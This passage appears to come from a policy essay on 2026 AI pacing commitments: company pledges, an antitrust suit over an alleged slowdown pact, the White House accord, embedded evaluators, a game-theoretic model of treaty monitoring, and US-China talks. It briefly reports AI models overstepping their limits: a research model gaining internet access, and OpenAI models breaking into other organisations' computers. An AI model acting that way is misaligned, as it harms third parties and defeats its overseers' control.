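All three replies count as public support, but none named a speed, a starting date or a penalty. According to Kanchwala's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, Altman later backed safety evaluations, independent auditors and shared standards, but said that pacing did not mean stopping innovation. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) adds that he accepted that the shift towards safety would have a downside.

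David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he said, people would know that they were only after favourable regulation. The challenge was hostile but had some logic. A company that supports joint restraint gives up nothing until the others agree to it, so rivals learn little from its support about what it would actually do. They would learn more if it slowed down alone.

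### The antitrust suit

On 18 September four people who pay for AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They accuse the companies of breaking section 1 of the Sherman Act, the US law against agreements between competitors that restrain trade. The plaintiffs want a court order and triple damages, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026).

In their complaint, the plaintiffs rely almost entirely on public statements. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance. Amodei had written that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", and Altman had replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for one. The plaintiffs say this shows that both understood the legal risk. They also cite OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, who said the company had been working with Anthropic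 and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs trace the alleged coordination back to the July employee statement.

The plaintiffs may struggle to prove that the companies agreed on anything. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the US Supreme Court held that a complaint must allege more than parallel conduct by rivals. Companies that watch each other and slow down independently break no law, so a trigger strategy is legal if nobody discusses it. Three replies on social media, each vague about terms, are weak evidence of a contract. Lehane's remark could matter more, depending on what the companies discussed.

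If AI companies agreed to limit how fast they develop AI, safety would be a weak defence against an antitrust charge. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding would lead to unsafe buildings. It held that a defendant cannot justify restricting competition on the grounds that competition itself is harmful. Informal approval from officials would not help much either. In 1940 the court upheld the convictions of oil companies for propping up prices, and said that the government's knowledge of their scheme gave them no immunity.

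The plaintiffs object to companies that "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", but not to a company slowing down on its own or to companies asking Congress for regulation. US antitrust law therefore leaves companies free to make unconditional promises, which rivals can exploit, but makes them wary of the joint agreements that could protect them.

### How antitrust law raises the cost of coordination

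The threat of damages reduces the value of cooperation, C. In the running example, an agreement at δ = 0.5 holds as long as the expected legal cost is no more than 0.4 per period, but at δ = 0.35 it ends if that cost exceeds 0.07. Each defendant in an antitrust case can be liable for the full damages.

Antitrust law also makes an agreement harder to monitor. Rivals that exchange details of their training plans could catch cheats and clear up false alarms, but a plaintiff could use the same exchanges as evidence of collusion. If a company that had gone too fast paid compensation, that would look even more like collusion. And a court that considers a speed limit illegal will not enforce it, so even companies in the same country have to rely on a self-enforcing agreement.

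Supporters of an antitrust exemption can argue that companies cannot settle the details of a slowdown if their lawyers won't let them talk. Amodei's request was narrow, since the government would only have to permit the talks, not join them. A 2015 law set a precedent by exempting companies from antitrust liability when they shared information about cyber threats. But that exemption covered warnings, and a joint limit on the pace of AI development would restrict competition directly.

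Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, said "there is no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an antitrust exemption, because they could use it to collude and stifle competition. Theory supports this worry, since three or more competing companies can gain from slowing down together even if AI is harmless. So an exemption for "safety conversations" could protect an ordinary cartel unless someone outside the industry checked what the companies agreed to.

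Congress could also limit by law how fast companies develop AI. Companies that obeyed the limit would not be colluding, and the government could punish those that broke it. This is a strong argument against an exemption, if Congress is willing to act. A milder option is for regulators to publish guidance on what rivals may discuss. This seems a sensible first step because it could make it safer to share test results and warnings about dangerous models, but it probably could not protect an agreement to develop more slowly.

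### An accord without a speed limit

OpenAI paused again on 20 September, when a research model gained limited access to the internet. It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. On 28 September it also halted the launch of a new model over safety concerns. The same day, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document their safety measures before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI took these steps unilaterally, in response to its own problems.

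On 29 September Trump and the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its main terms are that each company would set up strong internal controls, have an independent auditor test them, and create a board committee to review the auditor's findings (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". Its text says that it may eventually make sense to turn the steps into law.

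The accord is a joint agreement, but these terms don't limit how fast a company may develop AI. Trump said earlier that day that the government would not limit the technology. The companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised to, so signing required little extra from them. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks said that the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety.

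Independent auditors could still help. According to Basu, the New York Times reported on the day of the accord that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed safety concerns from their own staff several months before the company's models first broke into other organisations' computers. An outside auditor with enough access might have made those concerns harder to ignore.

### The evaluators move in

Anthropic kept its promise on evaluators. In October it announced that six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports. In mid-November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the organisations that would assess the company's work from inside. OpenAI's rules include cooling-off periods for assessors and procedures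 for settling disputes. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These arrangements are the closest thing the industry has to inspection. But the companies have no common limit on pace, so an evaluator can only compare each company with its own policies. And if a report that a company has sped up is published months late, the company's rivals may have no time to respond.

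Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that unconditional promises can work through imitation, which he calls a "race to the top". In his account, job candidates who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice tell the companies they turned down, which then become more interested in the same practice. The spread of evaluators gives this argument some support, since OpenAI announced its assessors about a month after Anthropic announced METR's access. But OpenAI had also just signed an accord that called for outside auditors and was facing lawsuits over the Hugging Face attack, so imitation may not be the reason.

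Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence, and so draws its rivals into both races. He adds that a company in second place can set an example too. Amodei acknowledges the tension, but says the approach works best for the leading company. Using evaluators is also easy to copy, because it costs little compared with a slower launch.

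### Did anyone slow down?

The November releases show no sign of a slowdown. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. It scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. The previous record, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, was five points lower. The research group Epoch AI reported that the new score was above the earlier trend. By 17 November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly matched it.

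These scores are a poor measure of restraint, however. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year. At that rate, a company that made no progress for six weeks would fall behind by about 1.6 points, which is less than the gap between two successive record scores. Also, much of the work on a model released in November happens months earlier, so if companies slowed down during the autumn, the effect may not appear until 2027.

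Anthropic's slowdown became public on 30 November. The company had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect against theft of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees to safety-related work.

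Anthropic's six-week delay is the best evidence that a company slowed down voluntarily. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, the delay could use up half of it. But Anthropic had set the higher standard itself and could judge when it had met it. It also kept selling its existing products during the delay.

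Anthropic made a smaller promise at the same time. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on improving later ones. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this hopelessly inadequate, and supposes that AI could reach a dangerous level after six more generations of Claude, in which case the waiting periods would total 84 days. The actual delay would be shorter, because Anthropic's researchers can keep working with older models in the meantime.

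The promise is also much weaker than the law Amodei wants. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that Amodei's proposed law would require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Over six generations, the waits would total 12 to 18 months. The gap between the promise and the proposed law fits a prisoner's dilemma, in which a company will accept a long wait if its rivals must wait too, but only a short one if it waits alone. Parekh also notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the news, so investors do not seem to have expected these steps to cost it much.

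On the same day, OpenAI proposed that all AI companies agree to limit how far AI may exceed human abilities and to require proof of adequate safeguards before each increase. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. OpenAI said that its September pause had come "at a real competitive cost", and that shared rules would keep careful companies from falling behind. The proposal is still a statement of public support, though for a joint agreement that would limit capabilities directly.

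Critics who want a longer slowdown think all these steps are too small. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would take many years, longer than the American lead over China allows.

### Was a promise broken?

The table places the main cases in the four categories. OpenAI's pauses are not in it because they were actions, not promises.

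| Case | Kind | Would it limit pace? | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's scaling policy of 2023 | Nearly unconditional | Yes, at dangerous capability levels | Replaced in February |
| Anthropic's scaling policy of 2026 | Mainly conditional | Yes, if Anthropic leads and sees grave risk | Company has delayed one model |
| OpenAI's and Google's rival clauses of 2025 | Conditional | Only through required safeguards | OpenAI has been rewriting its framework |
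| July employee statement | Public support | No | No shared system for pacing yet |
| Anthropic's promise on evaluators | Unconditional | No | Kept |
| Replies to Amodei on 12 September | Public support | No | No agreed speed |
| White House accord | Joint | No | Voluntary |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Unconditional | Slightly | Newly adopted |
| OpenAI's proposed capability limits | Public support | Yes, if adopted | No terms yet |

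One reading of 2026 is that restraint gave way to competition. Anthropic abandoned its strongest promise in February. OpenAI launched Astra within weeks of announcing a slowdown. Two months after four companies endorsed pacing, two of them released record-setting models almost back to back. Amodei, who had started the September debate, wrote in November that stopping or pausing AI development was "infeasible and undesirable".

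The other reading is that the companies never agreed to limit their pace, so they had no limit to break. Amodei had already written in his September essay that pacing did not mean halting. The accord called for controls and audits, and none of its main terms forbade a new model.

The second reading fits the events since September better. No joint promise in the table limits pace, and the one clear promise from that period, on evaluators, has held. The first reading is correct for February, when Anthropic weakened a commitment because its rivals had not made the same one. The pauses and delays since August, by contrast, suggest slightly more restraint than the companies had promised.

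This history therefore provides little evidence about whether an agreement on pace would survive a shock, because the companies have not yet made one. A test would require them to agree on a limit precise enough for an evaluator to determine that someone had exceeded it. As of October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* still promised concrete pacing proposals "soon", and the proposal that followed in November left the first limit blank.

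## How long a paused country has to answer a secret advance

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published Plan A, a much more complete proposal for states. It describes year by year how the United States and China could delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group's *AI 2040* presents the plan as a recommendation rather than a prediction.

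Plan A assumes that each country will cheat if it can. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, trace existing chips, and move nearly all of them into data centres that both sides can audit. The group behind the plan estimates that it could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author wrote parts of the plan. Companies keep training models under a shared capability cap that rises at the same rate in both countries. In 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, progress stops for five years while those AIs work on safety.

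Such a pause can hold only if each country has time to respond when the other secretly breaks it. A breakout is a secret advance aimed at a decisive lead. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calculates the response window, the time a country has to discover the other's breakout and still respond usefully. In Gan's main example, the window shrinks throughout the pause, and after 18.9 months the agreement is no longer worth the cost of monitoring it.

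### Why a halted leader stays ahead

A country that is behind advances partly through its own research and partly by learning from the leader. It can copy the leader's methods, train on the output of the leader's models, or steal the models. Gan calls learning from the leader "diffusion" and assumes that it closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month. If b is the speed of the follower's own research, G the gap in capability and k the share that diffusion closes each month, the follower advances at a speed of b + kG.

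When the leader halts, the follower has less and less left to learn, so it slows down as it gets closer. It draws level after

**(1/k) × ln(1 + kG/b)** months.

Suppose the follower is six months behind and has been keeping pace, with diffusion supplying 80 per cent of its progress. In the first six months after the leader halts, the follower closes about 69 per cent of the gap. The rest takes another six months, because by the end the follower moves at only a fifth of its original speed. A six-month lead therefore gives the leader 12 months before the follower catches up.

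Those 12 months are an input to the model, however. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) estimates that the United States leads China by four to eight months, and that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Gan takes a six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up time as targets, then calculates how much diffusion they imply. In the full model, where research speeds up over time, diffusion accounts for 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress, though nobody has measured the true share. In the simpler formula above, the same 12 months would imply 94 per cent if the lead were four months and 58 per cent if it were eight.

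A leader that pauses alone has to restart within those 12 months or lose its lead. If both countries pause, neither gains on the other and they can wait longer. In Gan's simulations, the risk of a global catastrophe is 80 per cent if both countries race and 29 per cent if the leader alone pauses for 12 months and does safety research meanwhile. A joint pause of 24 months lowers it to 7 per cent, but only if the first country to develop AI beyond the top human experts can then protect everyone from the other's AI. If it can't, the risk after the joint pause is 79 per cent.

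### What deters and what both will pay for

Gan's game covers a single review date during the pause. The leader proposes a level of monitoring. If the follower refuses, both race. If it accepts, both pay for the monitoring, and each then either complies or secretly advances.

The payoffs come from the running example, and Gan builds them from assumptions about what governments care about. Survival is worth 1 to each country. Strategic control is worth another 4, which the two split equally unless one breaks out successfully and takes it all. The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if neither advances, 20 per cent if one does and 40 per cent if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. Mutual restraint is then worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5, and an unanswered breakout is worth 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2. The same method gives 1.0 for a race and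 0.6 for waiting while the rival advances.

In the repeated game, the punishment for cheating came in later periods, but here it comes at once. If monitors find the breakout within the window, the honest country restarts its own programme and both countries get R. If they find it too late, the cheating country gets T and the honest country gets S. The threat to restart is credible because R is higher than S.

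Let m be the average number of findings per month that monitoring would produce during a breakout, and w the length of the window in months. The chance of a finding in time is 1 − e^(−mw). A country complies if C is at least as large as what it can expect from cheating:

C ≥ e^(−mw) × T + (1 − e^(−mw)) × R.

Solving for m gives the least monitoring that deters a breakout:

**m ≥ ξ/w, where ξ = ln((T − R)/(C − R))**

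With these payoffs, the minimum ξ is ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. At this minimum, monitors have a 32 per cent chance of catching a breakout in time. This equals the cooperation threshold of 0.318 in the first section, because the chance of being caught takes the place of the discount factor used there.

Monitoring also has to be worth its price. If each unit costs a country η (eta), the country accepts only if C − ηm is at least R, which it can get by refusing. So

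**m ≤ (C − R)/η**

Gan sets η at 27. Each country will then pay for at most 1.5/27 = 0.056 findings a month, or one every 18 months on average. Both conditions can hold only if the window is at least ξη/(C − R) = 6.89 months. With a shorter window, the monitoring needed to deter a breakout costs more than the agreement is worth.

Even when both conditions hold, mutual racing remains an equilibrium, as in the repeated game.

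### A lead that stays the same and buys less time

Countries that stop improving their models may keep building data centres. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months throughout the pause. Because extra chips bring diminishing returns, the speed of research on a given model doubles only every year. After 24 months of perfect compliance, a follower would have 16 times its initial computing power and could do its own research four times as fast.

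Its models are no better than before, so an inspector who tested both countries' models would find the same gap as on the first day. Unlike in Powell's theory of war, the measured balance of power does not change, but cheating could overturn it sooner. The catch-up time roughly halves in those 24 months, rather than falling by three-quarters, because diffusion, which supplies most of the follower's early progress, does not speed up with computing power.

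| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Findings needed per month | Average time to a finding (months) | Payoff after monitoring costs | Does the agreement pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 31 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 22 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 19 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 15 | 0.70 | No |

Racing is worth 1.0, so by month 24 both countries would rather race than pay for enough monitoring. Better inspection could still deter cheating then, but neither country would agree to fund it. The window reaches the critical 6.89 months at month 18.9, the last date at which Gan's example supports the agreement.

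### What moves the date

The next table changes one feature of the example at a time. The agreement holds only if a breakout would need at least the number of months in the middle column to succeed.

| Change | Months needed | Last supportable month |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.9 | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 3.4 | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 13.8 | Never |
| Restarting takes one month | 7.9 | 14.8 |
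| Restarting takes two months | 8.9 | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 5.4 | 25.5 |
| Leader would get 55% of control in a race | 8.9 | 10.8 |
| Follower has equal computing power but is six months behind | 6.9 | Never |
| Rivals are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 6.9 | 12.4 |

Gan's example has a planned pause of 36 months. If the monitoring cost is halved, the agreement lasts for the whole period in which a breakout is possible. That period ends at month 31.8, after which a cheater could not catch up before the pause ends.

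Each month of delay in restarting shortens the window to respond by a month. This makes the agreement end about four months earlier, because the window otherwise shrinks by only about a quarter of a month for every month that passes. A government that needs two months to authorise and restart a training programme therefore loses about eight months of the agreement.

The matched-safety term commits the follower to as much safety research as the leader does, and inspectors check this along with the pause. The commitment lapses if either country breaks the agreement, so it makes only cooperation safer. In the simulations, it cuts the risk of catastrophe during and after a 36-month pause by 32 per cent. Gan applies the same cut to the 10 per cent risk in the game, which raises C from 2.5 to 2.6. This small increase adds more than six months because a higher C makes cheating less tempting and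 monitoring more worth its cost. The gain disappears if checking the safety research raises the cost of monitoring by more than 27 per cent.

Rivals that are nearly equal have less time. A follower that relies on its own research does not slow down as it approaches the leader, and all of its progress speeds up as computing power grows. If the follower has as much computing power as the leader and learns nothing from the leader, it closes a six-month gap in 4.4 months, which is too short for the agreement to start. The two could start the agreement if monitoring cost half as much.

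When countries are also level in capability, a cheat has no one to catch up with, and any secret advance puts it ahead immediately. Gan therefore asks how large a lead would be decisive. If a decisive lead is the progress a country makes in the first 12 months at full speed, the agreement lasts until month 12.4. If six months' progress is enough, the agreement can't start. If a cheat must reach AI that surpasses top human experts, the agreement lasts until month 22.8.

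The last date depends heavily on how fast computing power grows, but only slightly on the overall speed of AI progress. If computing power doubled every three months instead of every six, the date would fall to month 10.9. When Gan assumes that going from automated coding to AI beyond the top human experts takes 36 months at full speed instead of 18, the date moves only to month 19.1.

### Deterred breakouts would usually succeed

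When monitoring is just strong enough to deter a breakout, an attempt still has a 68 per cent chance of success. A country holds back because being caught would leave it 1.5 worse off than complying, while getting away with it would leave it only 0.7 better off. Deterrence in this sense concerns incentives, so we can infer little from it about what happens if a government breaks out anyway.

Even with the most monitoring that both countries would pay for, a breakout at the start of the pause would have a 51 per cent chance of success. Cutting that chance to 10 per cent would require 0.19 findings a month, which at Gan's price would cost each country 5.2, more than three times what it gains from the agreement.

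An agreement with so little protection depends on both governments judging the payoffs correctly. If one of them thinks an unanswered breakout is worth 4.0 instead of 3.2, deterring that government would take a window of 12.5 months, longer than the 12 available on the first day. A government that overestimates the value of a breakout by a quarter could therefore make the agreement unworkable, and a rival unaware of the error would sign and pay for monitoring that deters nobody.

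### How much the 18.9 months depend on

Gan says that the values for survival and control are not based on measurements, and describes the date as a boundary for the stated inputs, not an estimate of how long a treaty would last. The cost of monitoring is chosen just as freely, and the result depends heavily on it. At 27 per unit, monitoring takes 57 per cent of the gain from cooperation on the first day. If monitoring AI were as cheap relative to an arms race as nuclear inspections are, the time limit would hardly matter. Below a unit cost of about 16, the agreement in Gan's example would hold for as long as a breakout could succeed.

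Gan leaves out the risk that inspectors learn secrets, and assumes that every finding is true. Even one false alarm every 100 months on average would give a 30 per cent chance of at least one during a 36-month pause. If the countries waited to confirm each finding, the delay would use up part of the time they have to respond.

The game treats each review date separately, with the same payoffs at each. But C is the value of a pause that runs to its end, so governments that expected the agreement to fail in month 19 would value it less in month 1 and might not join. On the other hand, the prospect of renewing the agreement would give both governments a further reason to comply, as in the repeated game.

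Whether a follower gains anything by catching up is also debatable. In Gan's calibration, a follower that breaks out on the first day, while the leader waits out the full 36 months, overtakes the leader's frozen models but then has nobody left to learn from. After restarting, the leader passes it and is still the first to develop AI that surpasses top human experts, in month 39.6. Breaking out benefits the follower only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, for example in a military confrontation. If only finishing first matters, this follower has little to gain from cheating and the 18.9-month limit does not apply.

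The leader might break out too. Gan's main example gives the follower a fixed 12 months to respond, but the leader's computing power also grows. If 12 months' progress at full speed would be decisive for the leader, its breakout becomes the more urgent threat and the last date falls to month 12.4.

The most damaging test replaces the game's 40 per cent risk for a race with the 80 per cent from Gan's own simulations. With the other values unchanged, racing is then worth −0.2, which is worse than letting the rival go ahead. The honest country would not restart even if it caught the cheat, so no amount of monitoring deters a breakout. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less deadly, and the threat to restart becomes credible after 6.1 months. By month 10.4, the window for answering a secret advance is too short. The agreement can hold only between those two dates, and the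 countries would have to get through the first six months without it.

The agreement still breaks down in a milder scenario. If unpaced development by the leader carries a 25 per cent risk instead of 75, a race between the two countries carries 28 per cent. Restarting is then credible from the first day, but cooperation prevents so little harm that neither country will pay much for monitoring. The agreement lasts until month 0.1, or month 5.3 if monitoring costs half as much. Fudenberg and Koh found that greater danger favours pacing, but in Gan's game the danger has to be large enough to make restraint valuable and small enough that an honest country would still be willing to race.

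### Would Plan A run out of time?

Gan proposes the clock as a test for Plan A, whose five-year pause is much longer than 18.9 months. But the example differs from the plan in several ways, some of which would give a paused country more time to respond and others less.

Plan A projects that computing power will grow more slowly during the pause than the fourfold a year Gan assumes. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* (2026) quotes the plan's figures, which amount to computing power multiplying by 1.3 to 2 each year from 2034 to 2040. With these slower rates in Gan's equations and everything else unchanged, the agreement would last between three and a half and 11 years, so a five-year pause could fit within it.

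Plan A also makes the two countries more alike. It publishes AI research and cuts the ratio of American to Chinese computing power from ten to one before the deal to less than two to one by 2040. If the rivals are equal and a 12-month lead is decisive, the same slow growth gives the paused country roughly two to five years to respond. Plan A's pause begins at about the level of AI ability where Gan's model ends. In that model, AI at that level makes research ten times as fast on the same chips as at the start of Gan's pause, and a country that cheated on Plan A would have that help from the first day.

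The amount of computing power a cheat can use in secret may matter more than any of this. In Gan's model, the follower runs its whole national programme undetected, including every chip it has added since the pause began. Plan A puts new chips in audited data centres, so a hidden project would have to rely on the 1.5 per cent of chips that inspectors failed to trace. If Gan's follower had only 1.5 per cent of its original computing power, and that stock never grew, it would need about 33 months to catch up whenever it started, so the paused country's time to respond would no longer shrink as the pause went on. Astral Codex Ten reports that, by the plan's own estimate, a hidden project of this size would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage.

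Audits do not stop a country from seizing its own data centres and using them openly, or from deceiving the auditors for a few days. Forethought calls the growing stock of restrained computing power "dry tinder" for an intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which AI rapidly improves AI. Plan A estimates that ten times the computing power makes an explosion about five times faster, and its scenario has 100 times as much by 2033 and 10,000 times as much by 2040. An explosion that would once have taken a year could then take two weeks in 2033 and as little as a day in 2040. If that is right, it is far too optimistic to expect that a paused country would have months to respond.

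Plan A answers this with "mutually assured compute destruction". The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, where China could destroy them, and China would put its own in Canada. Each country's chips would also stop working without regular permission from the other. A country that caught its rival in a breakout would destroy the rival's data centres, knowing it would lose its own in return.

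Forethought doubts that inspectors could detect a breakout fast enough, or that a country could destroy the data centres before the cheating country copied its new models elsewhere. The greatest doubt is whether the honest country would go through with the attack. It would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then make up most of the economy, and doing so would not restore its lead. Under Gan's credibility condition, retaliation has to be better than waiting at the moment a government must choose, and here waiting looks better. Nuclear deterrence is a discouraging precedent, because fear of a counterstrike keeps each side from attacking.

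A dangerous advance in AI would also be harder to confirm than a missile launch. Radar can show that missiles are in the air, but *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026) objects that evidence of an AI advance would be more like the verdict of a panel of experts known for disagreeing. The critique adds that Plan A has no procedure for settling disputes short of destruction. In the plan's own example, a Chinese company finds a way for AI to keep learning on the job, American regulators want it banned, and the two presidents bargain and threaten until one gives way. One of the plan's authors replied that they had debated how much structure to impose, and that even a deal without such procedures would be a significant improvement on no deal.

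Forethought leans towards the opposite kind of pause, which would freeze chip construction and let software advance slowly. In Gan's model, the response window would then stop shrinking, because the follower's research capacity would no longer grow while its models stood still. However, software advances leak to hidden projects more easily than chips do, and larger models that reason in readable text are probably safer than smaller ones whose reasoning nobody can follow. Part of Forethought's case for starting with software is that a government can add chips later but will be very reluctant to destroy them.

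## Restraint between the United States and China

Plan A begins with a deal far beyond anything the United States and China have announced. By early December 2026 the two governments had agreed to talk about AI and had endorsed some general principles, but neither had accepted a limit on how fast it develops AI or how capable its models may become.

### What each side says they agreed

Days after Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China's foreign ministry said that he and President Xi Jinping had agreed to a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The two leaders signed nothing on AI, as Stan (2026) noted in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*.

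Just before Xi came to Washington in September, officials held a first round of the dialogue, Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. But Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026).

After the summit, the White House announced a channel for reporting incidents and a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, notes that the announcement did not define an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, writes that it is also unclear what each side would tell the other. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that dialogue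 must not "drift toward global governance".

China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, gave a different account in Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026), saying that the presidents agreed to make good use of AI dialogues and work together to prevent misuse. He did not mention an incident channel and still said "artificial intelligence", although the White House had announced that both leaders would use the new name.

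The accounts differed again after the presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) does not mention military AI. It reports that Xi called for more coordination on safety and for AI to remain under human control, but not that Trump agreed.

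| Item | American account | Chinese account | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | Exchange views on risks and benefits | Make good use of AI dialogues | Communication |
| Incident channel | Agreed in September | Not in Wang's briefing | Communication |
| Misuse of AI | Not reported | Prevent it together | Shared principle |
| Human control | No major military operation without a human | Xi's call for AI in general | Shared principle |
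| Pace or capability of AI | No limit | No limit | – |

Bessent's version of the military understanding would limit conduct if China confirmed it and both sides said what it covered. Udinmwen (2026) observes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how it would work. Biden and Xi reached a narrower but firmer understanding in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts.

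An incident channel could help a future agreement survive false alarms. In the earlier case with a 30 per cent chance of a false alarm, deterring cheating took 19 periods of racing after each alarm. If officials could use the channel to clear up half of the false alarms and none of the real ones, two periods would be enough. But a government that has cheated can also use the channel to make excuses. If its excuses work as often as honest explanations, the chance of an alarm halves whether or not anyone has cheated, and no length of punishment deters cheating. The channel therefore needs a way to check what the other side reports, and neither government has announced one.

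### DeepSeek and the size of the American lead

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to OpenAI's best public reasoning model on several tests. DeepSeek said the final training run for R1's base model cost under $6 million, not counting earlier research and experiments. On 27 January Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value, and Trump called R1 a "wake-up call" for American industry.

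R1 was an informational shock because it made Americans think the gap between US and Chinese AI was smaller than they had believed. Theoretical models differ on whether a smaller gap makes a race more likely. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, states that are nearly level are the most likely to race. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader is more willing to wait for a rival that is close behind. Trump responded to R1 by calling for more competition.

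It is harder to show that R1 changed policy. Trump revoked Biden's main AI order on 20 January and announced a huge data centre project the next day, both before the market panic. R1 is more likely to have influenced the April 2025 decision to require a licence for selling Nvidia's H20 chip to China. A House committee published a report on DeepSeek the same week and urged tighter controls. But according to Nvidia, the government's stated reason was that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer, and Trump reversed the decision that summer. R1 clearly changed the debate, but only the timing suggests that it affected this decision.

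The debate also did not settle what R1 implied about export controls. Some Americans concluded that the controls had failed, while others concluded that they needed to be stricter. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money, which supports the second view.

### Chips and trade

The link between economic shocks and policy is much better documented. In October 2025 China announced sweeping export controls on rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics, and Trump threatened an additional 100 per cent tariff, but within weeks the two countries made a truce. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) lists a Chinese commitment to effectively eliminate those controls. In return, the United States suspended an expansion of its own export controls for a year.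 As in the oil price war of 2020, both sides moved towards a deal because the confrontation made them see how much they could lose, but the deal did not limit AI.

The latest chip dispute began on 16 November 2026, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, when the US Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips abroad. The rule took effect on the day Trump met Xi. A data centre now needs a licence to use such chips if it provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also requires licences for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

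The rule's stated purpose was to close a loophole. Tang (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* that it followed a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Congress was also pressing for tougher controls. BIS (2026), which issued the rule, says that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote it. Treasury Secretary Bessent had also led the talks on the incident channel.

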